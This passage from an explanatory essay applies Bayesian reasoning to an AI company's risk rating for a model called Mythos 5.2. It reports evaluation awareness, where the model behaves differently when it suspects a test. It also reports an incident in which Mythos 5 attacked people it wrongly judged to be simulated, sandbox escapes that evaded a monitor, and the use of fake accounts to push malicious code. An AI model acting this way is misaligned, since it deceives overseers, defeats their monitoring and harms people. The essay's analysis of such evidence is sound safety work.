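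**Evidence about *w*.** Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI found the same problem before the release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

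A model may suspect that it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Its suspicion alone therefore doesn't justify setting *w* at 0.96, which would lower the ratio to 1.03.

Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring *w*. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript of an automated behaviour audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages still don't measure *w*, because the choice might have been harmless. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size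 or direction of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

It is unclear whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse than it would in real use. In the British incident, believing it was in a test seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran simulated versions of the evaluation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that treats a suspected test as permission to misbehave would look worse in tests than in real use.

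So test awareness weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. A model may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Bad behaviour is hard to excuse by saying the model thought it was in a simulation, because some models say they are in one even when real customers are using them (UK AISI, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

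Better training could also explain the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about how much of newer models' better behaviour came from training rather than awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because the two best-informed organisations disagree, a listener can reasonably set *w* at one-half and also test the full range from 0 to 1.

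**Getting past monitors.** The last piece of evidence points the other way. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

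Several details make that less worrying. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and the researchers were testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. They had also told the model to escape, so the experiment measured its ability more than its inclination. But Anthropic's August argument relied partly on safeguards such as monitoring to limit the harm if a model misbehaved, and this result makes them look less dependable, so a ratio of 0.8 seems about right.

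Multiplying the starting odds of 2.33 by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.8 gives odds of 3.08, or a belief of about 75% that the rating is correct. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Belief that the rating is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 70% | 50% to 80% | 57% to 84% |
| *w*, the chance that a dangerous model would spot the test and behave well | 0.5 | 1 to 0 | 67% to 86% |
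| Ratio for evading monitors | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 70% to 79% |
| Ratio for the rating itself | 1.1 | 1 to 1.4 | 74% to 80% |

A fair summary is 75%, with a range from the high fifties to the mid-eighties. The answer would be 38% if every input took its worst value and 94% if every input took its best, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The starting belief affects the answer more than any other input, which is uncomfortable because it has the least support. Two people can read the same evidence about Mythos 5.2 and end up 27 points apart because they began 30 points apart. Among the pieces of evidence, test awareness changes the answer most, by 19 points, about three times as much as Anthropic's own reassurance.

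Researchers could estimate *w*, unlike the starting belief. If their tools are good enough, they could suppress the internal activity that goes with recognising a test and rerun the sandbox scenarios. If the model still escaped about as rarely as before, *w* would look small and a listener could move towards 86%. If it escaped much more often, the original score would be very weak evidence, and she would also have direct evidence of bad behaviour to count.

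### Common errors

An AI company's reassurance deserves no weight only if the company would give it equally often whether or not the claim was true. In that case, its silence would be no evidence either. People who distrust AI companies often give their reassurances no weight, but anyone who would be alarmed if Anthropic's next safety report left out the risk rating can't consistently call that rating worthless. In the first example, the company reassured people about 80% of its inadequate safeguards, and its reassurance still justified raising the belief by 3.5 percentage points.

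The opposite error is to become more worried after hearing a weak reassurance. If a company would call its safeguard strong whether or not it was, the ratio should be near 1, not below it. Other evidence may still be a reason to worry, and it helps to identify it separately. Suppose the company doesn't publish the safeguard's score on a test, though it has published that score for every earlier model. If that omission is only 0.6 times as likely when the safeguard is adequate as when it isn't, the omission and the reassurance together lower a 70% belief that the safeguard is adequate to 62%. The missing score causes the drop, so if the company publishes a good one next week, the listener should recover her confidence.

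Counting the incentive twice is harder to notice. In the first example, the calculation already includes the company's incentive, which is why the probability that the company would reassure people about an inadequate safeguard is as high as 0.80. A listener who also lowers her starting belief from 70% to 50% "because they profit from it" ends at 54% instead of 73.5%. The capability record can also lead to double counting. If a leader predicts capabilities too early because early dates attract investors, his record and his incentive overlap, and the listener shouldn't apply the full discount for both.

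Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore how reliable the source is, while the Bayesian approach can include it. But a source's unreliability is a reason to discount only the claims that a listener has to take on trust.

Finally, whether to act on a risk rating depends on what is at stake as well as on how likely the rating is to be correct. Suppose relying on the model brings a benefit of 1 if the rating is correct and a loss of *L* if it isn't. On average, relying on it is worthwhile only if the odds that the rating is correct are greater than *L*. The odds for Mythos 5.2 came to about 3. A firm that wants help with its advertising might lose half as much from a bad model as it would gain from a good one. It needs odds of only 0.5, so it could go ahead even if it were far more sceptical of the rating.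 An electricity company thinking of letting the model operate its network might lose 20 times as much as it could gain. It needs odds of 20, or a belief of just over 95%, so it should refuse, although it agrees with the first firm about the evidence.

Two more passes on outside tests, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the electricity company's confidence to about 97%. The tests would have to be independent, though, and a model that recognised one might well recognise the other. It may be easier to reduce the possible loss. If the company had engineers check each change the model suggested before making it, and this brought *L* down to 2, 75% would be enough.
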